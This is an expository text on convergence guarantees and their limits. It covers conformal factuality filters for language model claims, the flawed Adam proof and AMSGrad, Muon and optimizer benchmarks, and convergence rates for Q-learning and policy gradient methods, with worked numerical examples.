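An open question has too many possible answers to list, so Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply split conformal prediction to the individual claims in an answer. Deleting claims makes the answer less specific, so it is compatible with more possible facts, much as a larger prediction set allows more possible labels.

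Their method splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score. People check which claims are true in a small number of calibration answers. Each of these answers has a lowest confidence threshold that would remove all its false claims. With 100 calibration answers and a 90% target, the filter uses the 91st smallest of these thresholds and deletes every claim with a lower score from new answers. By the same argument about ranks, a filtered answer contains no false claims with probability at least 90%.

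The filter can remove many true claims. Suppose an answer has five claims with confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and only the third is false. Removing it requires a threshold above 0.70, which also removes the two true claims with lower scores. If the confidence scores are random numbers between 0 and 1 and every answer has ten claims, one of them false, the threshold is about 0.9. The filter then deletes 90% of all claims, true and false alike, and still meets its guarantee. A filter that returns only blank answers also meets the guarantee, because blank answers contain no false claims.

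The share of the answer that the filter keeps therefore matters as much as the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto tested their filter on two sets of factual questions and on mathematics problems, and report guarantees of 80 to 90% while keeping most of the original output. At 80%, up to one filtered answer in five still contains a false claim, which may be acceptable for a first draft but hardly for medical advice.

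In 2024 John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès addressed two weaknesses of this approach. The guarantee is an average over questions, so the filter may be much less reliable on some topics than on others, and the filter may delete many true claims. They extended the guarantee to hold within chosen groups of questions, and let the promised probability fall for an answer that would otherwise lose too many claims. They also trained the confidence scores so that the filter keeps more claims.

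Mathematical arguments are harder to filter because deleting one step can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the filter to handle this dependence between steps.

Two papers from 2026 examine what happens when the calibration data differ from the data the method is used on. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrates filters for openly available models either on claims from the same source as the test claims or on 50 claims generated by GPT-4 and checked by people. It finds that the filtering is not robust when the calibration claims differ from the test claims. A developer therefore can't simply reuse someone else's annotated claims, even though annotation is the expensive part of the method.

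The guarantee can fail even when the model and the kind of questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tests eight small language models on four datasets while varying quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is. Both can change the distribution of the scores, and tests that use the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstate how reliable the sets are after such a change. A developer who calibrates the full model and then ships a compressed one to phones needs to recompute the calibration scores with the compressed model.

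## Training optimizers: stochastic gradient descent, Adam and Muon

How good a trained model is depends partly on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts its weights during training. Adam, the most popular optimizer for neural networks, was published in 2014 with a proof that it converges. The proof was wrong, and on some very simple problems Adam converges to the worst possible answer, but most people kept using it.

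### Step sizes

Most optimizers are variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD takes a small batch of training examples and computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It then moves the weights $w_t$ a little way downhill:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \gamma_t\, g_t .$$

The gradient $g_t$ is noisy because it depends on which examples are in the batch. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro studied procedures of this kind in 1951, and their conditions on the step sizes $\gamma_t$ are still standard:

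$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_t^2 < \infty .$$

The first condition lets the weights travel any distance. Steps of $1/t^2$ violate it because they add up to only 1.64, so on a slope of 1 the weights never get further than that. The second condition limits the accumulated noise. A constant step of 0.1 violates it, so if the loss is $w^2/2$ and the gradient noise has variance 1, the weight keeps fluctuating around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Q-learning also needs both conditions, and steps of $1/t$ satisfy them.

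Bottou's convergence proof from the first section, for losses with a single minimum, relies on these two conditions and also assumes that the gradients grow at most linearly with the distance from the minimum. The proof tracks the squared distance to the minimum and shows that its expected increases have a finite sum. The same update formula covers the perceptron, multi-layer networks, K-means clustering and several other algorithms, so a theorem about it is little help in choosing between them.

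Some clearly bad step sizes also satisfy the conditions. With steps of $10^{-6}/t$, moving a distance of 1 down a slope of 1 takes a number of steps that is about 434,000 digits long. The conditions also place no restriction on a finite schedule, because any such schedule could be continued with steps of $1/t$, which satisfy them. In *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*, Heilman and Mohanty (2026) quote one finite schedule, used for OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3, which lowers the step size to 10% of its value before training stops.

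Convergence proofs for neural networks usually establish only the weaker guarantee from the first section, that the gradient tends to zero. A useless rule can also satisfy it. In a multi-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient is zero when all the weights are zero, because each layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights or outputs of other layers. A rule that sets all the weights to zero on its first step and leaves them there therefore satisfies the guarantee, even though the resulting network gives the same output for every input.

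Stronger claims are hard to prove and sometimes false. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that SGD and Adam fail to converge to the best possible weights when training certain ReLU networks. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026) applies one convergence theorem to many methods, much as Bottou did, but the version for AMSGrad, a modification of Adam, assumes that the weights stay bounded.

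### Adam and the proof that failed

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, propose keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 .$$

Apart from a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon},$$

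where $x_t$ is the weight, $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With the default settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam averages over roughly the last 10 gradients and the last 1,000 squared gradients. If every gradient for some weight were a hundred times larger, Adam's steps would hardly change, whereas SGD's steps would be a hundred times larger.

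Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's regret grows only like $\sqrt{T}$ on any sequence of convex losses with bounded gradients, provided that the weights stay in a bounded region, the learning rate falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and $\beta_1$ decays towards zero. The average regret would then tend to zero. They noted that this analysis doesn't apply to non-convex problems such as neural networks, where they relied on experiments.

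Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, gave a counterexample with a single weight $x$ between −1 and 1. The losses repeat every three rounds:

$$f_t(x) = \begin{cases} Cx & \text{if } t = 1, 4, 7, \dots \\ -x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad C > 2 .$$

Over three rounds the losses add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best fixed choice is $x = -1$. Suppose $C = 3$. Over one cycle, gradient descent moves $x$ by $-3 + 1 + 1 = -1$ times the learning rate, which is the right direction. Reddi and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, which is 0.1 here. After a few cycles, Adam's steps settle into this pattern:

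| Gradient | $\sqrt{v_t}$ | Change in $x$, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +0.97 |

The total is +0.68, so $x$ drifts to +1, the worst point available. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ shrinks the one large gradient so much that the two small ones outweigh it. The loss over three rounds is 1 at $x = +1$ and −1 at $x = -1$, so the average regret approaches 2/3 instead of zero.

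Kingma and Ba tacitly assumed in their proof that the effective step size, $\alpha_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, never increases. It can increase in Adam because $v_t$ falls again after a large gradient.

### AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad as a repair. It divides by the square root of the largest $v_t$ so far, so the effective step size can never increase. In the example, AMSGrad divides all three gradients by about 2.86, and $x$ moves by −0.35 learning rates per cycle, towards the best point. They also gave a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. But Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found that this proof also contained an error, because it treated some changing settings as equal. They offered several ways to fix it.

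AMSGrad has a convergence guarantee, and in preliminary experiments by Reddi and colleagues it performed similarly to Adam or better on some common problems. But Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used.

AMSGrad's long memory can also be a disadvantage. Suppose a weight's gradients usually have size 1, and a faulty batch once produces a gradient of 1,000. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v_t$ jumps to about 1,000, so both optimizers shrink their steps by a factor of about 32. Adam has almost fully recovered after 10,000 steps, but AMSGrad keeps taking smaller steps for the rest of training.

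### Which comes first, the problem or the settings?

The counterexample with $C = 3$ doesn't make Adam fail at its default settings, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$. There, $v_t$ hardly changes within a cycle, and $x$ moves about 0.52 learning rates to the left per cycle, which is the correct direction. To make Adam fail under a wide range of settings, Reddi and colleagues change the problem so that $C-1$ gradients of −1 follow each gradient of $C$. With $C = 1{,}000$ and the default settings, the large gradient moves $x$ about 25 learning rates to the left, but the 999 small ones move it about 33 to the right.

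Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, object that practitioners work in the opposite order. They have a fixed problem and tune the settings to it. The two theorems can be put side by side:

- For all settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
- For every problem in a broad class, there are settings with which Adam converges, at least approximately.

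Both are true, and they differ in the same way as the no-free-lunch theorem and the consistency of Memorize. Ordinary gradient descent has this property too, and nobody concludes that it is broken. With a step size of 0.1 on the loss $15x^2$, each step replaces $x$ by $-2x$, so the method diverges, but any step size below 1/15 works.

The convergence result assumes that the gradient of each batch's loss changes at a limited rate and that the batch gradients are not too large compared with the full gradient. If $\beta_2$ is above a threshold that depends on the problem, and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, the smallest gradient in $T$ steps shrinks like $\log T/\sqrt{T}$, but generally only to a floor set by the noise. The floor disappears if every batch gradient is zero wherever the full gradient is zero, which can happen when a network is large enough to fit all its training data.

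However, the threshold for $\beta_2$ is very close to 1. From measurements on two image collections, Zhang and colleagues estimate that meeting it requires $1-\beta_2$ to be of order $1/n^3$, where $n$ is the number of batches in the dataset. With 1,000 batches this is one billionth, up to a constant, whereas the default is one thousandth. They acknowledge that the threshold is only a sufficient condition and may be far from what is needed in practice. So the theorem explains how Adam can converge despite the counterexample, but doesn't show that it converges with the settings people use.

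Their experiments are more reassuring. They tried 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on each of the two image collections, and even in the bad region, where both are small, the training error was only about 1.4 times as large as elsewhere. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, add that the threshold rises as batches get smaller. They advise raising $\beta_2$ when training with small batches goes badly.

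Heilman and Mohanty proved that for all $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, a three-round cycle with $C$ slightly above 2 drives Adam to the wrong end, so the counterexample does not need enormous gradients or the condition $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$. It also works if the losses arrive in random order. But by their formulas, the default settings fail only if $C$ is below about 2.00005, and the average regret is then less than 0.00004 per round. For $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common choice for language models, $C$ can be as high as about 2.003, and the average regret is still below 0.002. Adam therefore has no guarantee on these problems at any fixed setting, but at the usual settings the regret would be too small to notice.

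### Do rates rank optimizers?

A finite-time rate might distinguish between optimizers that all converge. For non-convex losses, theorists usually count the steps needed to bring the gradient down to a given size $\epsilon$. Yossi Arjevani and colleagues proved in 2019 that methods using only noisy gradients need, in the worst case, a number of steps of at least the order of

$$\frac{L\,\Delta\,\sigma^2}{\epsilon^4},$$

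as *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (2021) restates the result. Here $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, $\Delta$ is the distance of the initial loss from its minimum, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Halving the gradient takes 16 times as many steps, so it shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$.

Plain SGD already achieves this rate, and under these assumptions no optimizer can beat it in the worst case by more than a constant factor. But Adam trains language models much better than SGD does, so worst-case theory must leave out something about language.

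Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, identify word frequency as one such factor. A few words are very common and many are rare. Suppose for simplicity that each word has its own weights. A word that makes up 0.001% of the text then contributes 5,000 times less to the average gradient than a word that makes up 5%, so gradient descent learns it far more slowly. A method that uses only the sign of each gradient moves both words' weights equally fast, and Adam's division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ brings it closer to such a method.

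Kunstner and colleagues found that under gradient descent, the loss falls more slowly on rare words than on common ones, while Adam and sign-based methods are less sensitive to this imbalance. They reproduced the effect with image networks and even linear models by making the classes equally unbalanced. For an idealized version with infinitely small steps, they proved that gradient descent is slow on rare classes and sign descent is not. The proof relies on a narrow assumption, but it separates two methods that the worst-case bound does not distinguish. Kingma and Ba had noticed something similar with movie reviews, where most words are absent from any given review. Adam learned faster on this data than SGD with momentum.

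### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights of a layer as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It computes a running average $M_t$ of the gradients and decomposes it as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ measure the strength of the update in different directions. It then replaces $\Sigma$ with the identity matrix and steps along $-UV^\top$, so weak directions get the same weight as strong ones. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and −0.01 becomes one with entries 1 and −1. In practice, Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications.

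Most convergence proofs for Muon assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes gradually. *Improved Convergence Rates of Muon Optimizer for Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) compares earlier proofs and argues that they don't fully capture how Muon works, because of either their strong assumptions or the quantities they measure. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) analyses the approximate version that people run and again proves a rate of $T^{-1/4}$. Its bound is smaller than the best known bound for AdamW, a common variant of Adam, by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the dimension.

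That factor is hard to take literally as a prediction. If both bounds were tight and had equal constants, then with $d = 1{,}000$ AdamW would need a million times as many steps as Muon, but the largest speed-up over AdamW in the comparison below is 1.4. A better bound may reflect only a better proof. *Convergence of Practical Muon* itself leaves explaining Muon's advantages to future work.

Without smoothness, Muon can fail to converge even on a convex loss. Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions*, use a loss that depends on only two diagonal entries, $x$ and $y$, of a weight matrix:

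$$f = c\,|x+y| + |x-y|, \qquad 0 < c < 1 .$$

With $c = 0.5$ and a starting point of $x = 2$, $y = 1$, the gradient is $(1.5, -0.5)$. Muon without momentum, like sign descent, moves both entries equally far, $x$ down and $y$ up. Once $y$ exceeds $x$, it moves $x$ up and $y$ down. Unless the two entries become exactly equal, their sum stays at 3 and the loss never falls below 1.5, although its minimum is 0. Parshakova and colleagues prove that Muon with low momentum fails to converge from almost every starting point. For the higher momentum usual in practice, they prove non-convergence only for special starting points and step sizes that don't grow.

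They also repair the method. Their version remembers the part of each update that Muon's rescaling discards and adds it to the next one, a technique called error feedback. It provably converges on all convex losses with bounded slopes. They applied it to MuonMax, a variant of Muon, and measured the loss on validation data, where lower is better:

| Task | Muon | MuonMax | MuonMax with error feedback |
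|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying small photographs | 0.287 | 0.265 | 0.388 |
| Language model, 206 million weights | 3.01 | 3.27 | 3.43 |

The only version with the convergence guarantee did worst on both tasks, so the guarantee was a poor basis for choosing an optimizer for them. Parshakova and colleagues compare this result to AMSGrad and conclude that convex losses with kinks are probably the wrong model for understanding Muon. Convergence on such losses may still be desirable.

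### Measured speed-ups

Experiments can mislead too. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They found that many earlier claims that a new optimizer was twice as fast as AdamW relied on comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast.

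They therefore tuned each optimizer separately and counted how much text it needed to reach a given loss. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, all multiply gradients by matrices. Compared with AdamW, they needed up to about 29% less text for the smallest models (a speed-up of 1.4 times), but only about 9% less for the largest (1.1 times).

The ranking also depended on how long training lasted. Muon was the best choice when the amount of text was moderate for the model's size, but Soap and another matrix method overtook it at eight times the standard amount of about 20 tokens per weight. Rankings could also reverse within a single run as the learning rate fell, so an early lead did not reliably predict the final order.

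Andrei Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025 and found that two other optimizers, Mars and AdEMAMix, beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, where methods that average out noise have an advantage, while Wen's used at least 400,000. Wen's group also tuned Muon's learning rates more extensively. If they are right about batch size, the best optimizer depends partly on how many chips a laboratory has, since laboratories with more chips need larger batches to use them all.

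According to Parshakova and colleagues, some developers have already chosen Muon for much larger models, including Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, and DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. Both are roughly a thousand times the size of the largest model in Wen and colleagues' comparison, so no one can confidently extrapolate the falling speed-up to them.

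## Q-learning and policy gradients: convergence that can take exponentially long

In reinforcement learning, an agent collects its own data by acting, so a bad learning rule can keep the agent from collecting the data it needs to improve. The best-known convergence theorem in this field covers Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Under the theorem's conditions, Q-learning finds the best way to act in any finite environment. But with one common choice of step size, halving its error can take longer than the age of the universe, even in an environment with one state and one action.

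### The theorem and its conditions

In a Markov decision process, an agent observes a state $x$, chooses an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a new state $y$. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on $x$ and $a$. A reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 69 steps away counts for about half, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

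Let $Q^*(x,a)$ be the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $x$ and acts optimally afterwards. Anyone who knows these values can act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest one. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate $Q(x,a)$ for every pair of state and action. After each step it updates one entry, using a step size $\alpha$:

$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(x,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(y,b)\right].$$

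The expression in brackets is the target. It combines a real reward with another entry of the table, which may itself be wrong.

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that every entry in the Q-table converges to $Q^*(x,a)$ with probability 1 if the rewards are bounded and the step sizes for each state-action pair meet Robbins and Monro's conditions. These conditions require the step sizes for each pair to add up to infinity, so the agent has to try every action in every state infinitely often. An agent that enters a state it can't leave can't do this unless someone moves it. Watkins and Dayan acknowledge that this condition may seem strong, but say that no method could be guaranteed to find an optimal policy under weaker ones.

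In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) gave a different proof, which also covers agents that choose their actions based on past experience. He left the speed of convergence to further research.

The theorem covers the table, not the agent's behaviour. An agent that always acts at random can meet all the conditions, in which case its table converges to the optimal values but its behaviour never improves.

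### One state, one action

Suppose there is one state, one action and a reward that is always 0. The correct value is 0, but the table starts at 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the update becomes

$$Q_n = (1-\alpha_n)\,Q_{n-1} + \alpha_n \cdot 0.99\,Q_{n-1} = (1 - 0.01\,\alpha_n)\,Q_{n-1}.$$

There is no noise and nothing to explore, so only the step sizes matter:

| Step size at update $n$ | Updates to halve the error | Updates to reduce it to 1% | Meets the theorem's conditions |
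|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | about $10^{30}$ | about $10^{200}$ | yes |
| $n^{-0.6}$ | about 4,300 | about 465,000 | yes |
| $1/(1 + 0.01n)$ | 100 | 9,900 | yes |
| constant 0.1 | 693 | 4,603 | no |

With steps of $1/n$, the error shrinks like $n^{-0.01}$. A computer making a billion updates a second would need more than a thousand times the age of the universe to halve it. Only one schedule in the table violates the theorem's conditions, and it reaches 1% fastest.

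A step size of $1/n$ is a natural choice because it makes each estimate the plain average of all targets so far, which for coin tosses is the straight rule. But in Q-learning the early targets were computed from an inaccurate Q-table, and the average gives them as much weight as the recent ones.

Watkins and Dayan's proof helps explain where the number $10^{30}$ comes from. They imagine each experience written on a card, with the cards stacked in order and the starting value on the bottom card. To find the value of an action, a player works down the deck and tosses a biased coin at each matching card to decide whether to replay it. After replaying a card, the player can use only the cards below it. Watkins and Dayan prove that the current table contains exactly the optimal values of this game.

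With steps of $1/n$, the player is equally likely to replay any of the remaining cards, so it reaches the bottom card after about $\ln n$ replays. Even with $10^{30}$ cards, that is about 70 replays. Each replay discounts the wrong starting value by 1%, so about half of it remains after them.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that the problem is general. For steps of $1/n$, their bound on the time to convergence grows exponentially with $1/(1-\gamma)$, and they give a simple example where the time does grow this fast. For steps of $n^{-\omega}$ with $\omega$ between 1/2 and 1, the time grows only polynomially. The difference is easy to miss in tests with a short horizon. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, steps of $1/n$ halve the error in the one-state example after about 530 updates.

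### How many samples Q-learning needs

Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, determined how the number of samples depends on the discount factor when the step sizes are well chosen. They assume a simulator that returns a fresh reward and next state for every pair of state and action in each round. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and an error of at most $\varepsilon$ in every entry, Q-learning then needs on the order of

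$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, apart from logarithmic factors. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the values lie between 0 and 100. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an error of at most 1 takes $10^8$ samples for each pair.

Some other methods need only about $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, or $10^6$, samples for each pair. One of them estimates the transition probabilities from the data and then calculates the best policy for the estimated environment. No method can do substantially better in the worst case. Li and colleagues construct an environment with four states and two actions in which Q-learning really is slower by the extra factor of 100, so that factor isn't due to a weakness in their proof.

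The extra factor comes from the maximum in the target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. Q-learning passes such overestimates from state to state. If there is only one action, there is nothing to maximize over, and Li and colleagues prove that the third power is enough.

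Steps of $1/(1 + c(1-\gamma)n)$, where $c$ is a small factor, achieve these sample sizes, and so does a small constant step. The 1992 theorem doesn't cover constant steps, because with noisy data the estimates keep fluctuating, as they do in SGD. For a user who has chosen a target accuracy in advance, a constant step is as good as that convergent schedule and far better than steps of $1/n$.

### A combination lock

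A simulator that samples every state-action pair in every round removes the need to explore. Without one, an agent may have to find rare states by itself. Suppose a lock has two buttons and opens only after 50 correct presses in a row. One wrong press makes the attempt fail. The only reward is 1, for opening the lock.

An agent that presses at random opens the lock with probability $2^{-50}$ per attempt, so the first success takes about $10^{15}$ attempts on average. At 1,000 attempts a second, that is about 36,000 years. The convergence theorem still applies, since random pressing tries every action in every state infinitely often if the attempts go on forever.

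The most common exploration method, $\varepsilon$-greedy, picks the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random action otherwise. If all estimates start at 0, they stay at 0 until the first success, so until then all actions tie. If the method breaks ties at random, it is as slow as pressing buttons at random. If it breaks ties in favour of the left button and acts randomly 10% of the time, and the right button is always correct, its chance of success is about $10^{-65}$ per attempt.

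In *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) analyse a version of Q-learning that explores through optimism. Every estimate starts at $H$, the number of steps in an attempt, which is also the largest possible total reward when each step's reward is at most 1. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate. When it updates an estimate for the $t$-th time, it adds a bonus proportional to $\sqrt{H^3/t}$, up to a logarithmic factor.

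An action the agent has rarely tried therefore looks attractive. On the lock, the agent may first press the wrong button, but its estimates along the dead end fall as it keeps finding no reward there. When they are low enough, it tries the other button. It can learn from its failures without first having to open the lock by luck.

The regret over $T$ steps is at most of order

$$\sqrt{H^4 S A T},$$

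again apart from logarithms. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) turns a regret bound of this order into a number of attempts. About $H^5SA/\varepsilon^2$ attempts are enough to find a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The lock needs only two states, "correct so far" and "failed", because the table has separate entries for each step. To open the lock at least half of the time, the formula gives $5 \times 10^9$ attempts if we ignore constants and logarithms. For a lock with 100 steps, it gives 32 times as many, whereas random pressing needs about $10^{15}$ times as many.

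The regret bound also excludes the random agent, though the 1992 theorem applies to both agents. Random pressing loses almost one unit of reward per attempt, however long the agent runs, so its regret exceeds the bound's leading term after about a billion attempts.

But optimism alone is not enough. Jin and colleagues use steps of $(H+1)/(H+t)$, which give more weight to recent targets, and stress that with steps of $1/t$ the guarantee would become exponential in $H$. Their algorithm thus needs both optimism and a suitable step size to handle the two problems that the limit theorem ignores.

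### Policy gradients

Many modern systems adjust a policy directly instead of deriving it from a table of values. The softmax policy gradient method gives each action a score $\theta(s,a)$ and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta(s,a)}$. It then repeatedly changes all scores in the direction that increases the expected total reward. For each score, this gradient is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;A(s,a),$$

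where $d(s)$ measures how often the agent visits state $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the current probability of the action, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better the action is than the policy's average.

Because the expected reward is not a concave function of the scores, general theory guarantees only that the gradient tends to zero. In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019), Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proved that the policy converges to the best one if the method has a separate score for every pair of state and action, follows the exact gradient in small enough steps and can start in any state, but their theorem gives no rate of convergence.

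A rate is hard to get because the gradient for each action includes that action's own probability as a factor, so an action that the policy almost never takes gets almost no correction, however good it is. For example, with one state and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, a policy might start by choosing the better action once in a million times. With a step size of 0.4, the method then needs about 1.25 million steps to raise this probability to one half, which is where a policy with equal probabilities starts.

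Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the remaining loss shrinks like $1/t$. For a single state, their bound is of order

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the policy ever gives to the best action during training. To show that $c$ is above zero, they use Agarwal and colleagues' limit theorem, which doesn't give a number. So in general the rate contains a constant that the user can't calculate without knowing the best action and how training will go.

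For a single state with $K$ actions that all start with equal probability, the loss after $t$ steps is at most $5K^2/t$. With ten actions, this guarantees a loss of at most 0.05 after 10,000 steps.

The starting point can greatly affect how fast training goes. In one example, three actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Training goes quickly if their initial probabilities are 5%, 1% and 94%, but slowly if the first two are swapped. With 1% for the best action and 5% for the second-best, the second-best action's score grows more than four times as fast at first. Once the second-best action dominates, the policy's average reward is close to 0.9, so the best action's advantage is only about 0.1. The best action's score then grows slowly, because each update multiplies that advantage by the action's small probability.

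### A chain of delayed lessons

With many states, this effect can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed environments in which the method needs at least

$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,S^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

steps to bring the average loss down to 0.07, where $\eta$ is the step size and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. The number of states $S$ is raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with the horizon. The method has every advantage in this theorem. It knows the exact gradient, there are at most three actions per state, all actions start with equal probability, and training starts from all states equally often.

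The core of the construction is a chain of states. In each state, the agent can stop and collect a reward of about 0.5, or continue to earlier states in the chain, where an optimal agent would collect almost 1. A third action usually stops with about 0.5 but occasionally skips further down the chain. An optimal agent always continues, but continuing is better than the other actions only if the agent already chooses the right actions in the earlier states.

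At the start it doesn't, so continuing looks worse than stopping, and the gradient lowers the probability of continuing. By the time the agent has learned the right action in the earlier states, the probability of continuing from the later state has become tiny. The gradient now has the right sign but is multiplied by that tiny probability. For states beyond that one, the gradient changes sign even later, so their probabilities of continuing fall even further.

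Li and colleagues show that if one state takes $T$ steps to learn, the state two places later takes at least on the order of $T^{1.5}$ steps. If the first state takes 1,000 steps and we ignore constants, the third takes at least about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the eleventh $6 \times 10^{22}$.

Such environments are very artificial. The theorem requires the number of states to be at least a constant times $1/(1-\gamma)^6$, which is $10^{12}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$, and most of those states only control how often the agent visits the chain. Nobody has shown that ordinary problems have this structure. But the limit theorem also covers these environments, so by itself it can't guarantee faster convergence than this.

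The natural policy gradient method avoids the problem by rescaling the gradient so that the factor $\pi(a \mid s)$ disappears. With exact gradients, it needs on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, regardless of the number of states. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 100,000. Li and colleagues regard this as a reason for the practical success of two related algorithms, TRPO and PPO. The lower bound for the plain method shows that it is slower in the worst case. Comparing upper bounds alone would not have settled which method is faster, as with Muon and AdamW.

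Another remedy is to penalize policies that give any action a probability close to zero. For such a penalty, *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) restates a bound by Agarwal and colleagues that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. Mei and colleagues studied a milder penalty that favors more random policies. The error then shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, but the method converges to a policy that keeps some randomness and so isn't quite the best one.

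### When the table is too large

An environment with a screen has far too many states for a table, so a practical Q-learner computes its estimates from a smaller number of weights. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table. In 1995 Leemon Baird gave a small example in which this kind of weight update diverges, even though some choice of weights represents the true values exactly.

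Two states are enough to see how this happens. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. The estimated value of state 1 is a single weight $w$, and that of state 2 is $2w$. Both estimates are correct when $w = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a step size of 0.1, an update at state 1 moves $w$ towards the target $0.99 \times 2w$, which multiplies $w$ by 1.098. An update at state 2 multiplies $w$ by 0.996. If the learner updates both states equally often, a starting weight of 1 grows to about 7,700 after 100 updates of each.

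Smaller steps don't stop the weight from growing without limit as long as the step sizes add up to infinity, which the convergence theorem requires. Updating each state as often as the agent visits it does help, because the agent passes through state 1 once and then stays in state 2, where every update shrinks the weight. But Q-learning tries to learn the values of the best policy while following another one to explore, so how often it updates each state generally differs from how often the best policy would visit it.

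Q-learning with neural networks worked despite the lack of a convergence guarantee. In 2015 DeepMind described a deep Q-network that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. On 29 of them, it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score. DeepMind trained the network on random samples of stored past experiences and computed the targets from an older copy of the network that was updated only occasionally. Both changes made training more stable, but neither came with a proof of convergence. The network explored with the $\varepsilon$-greedy method and scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

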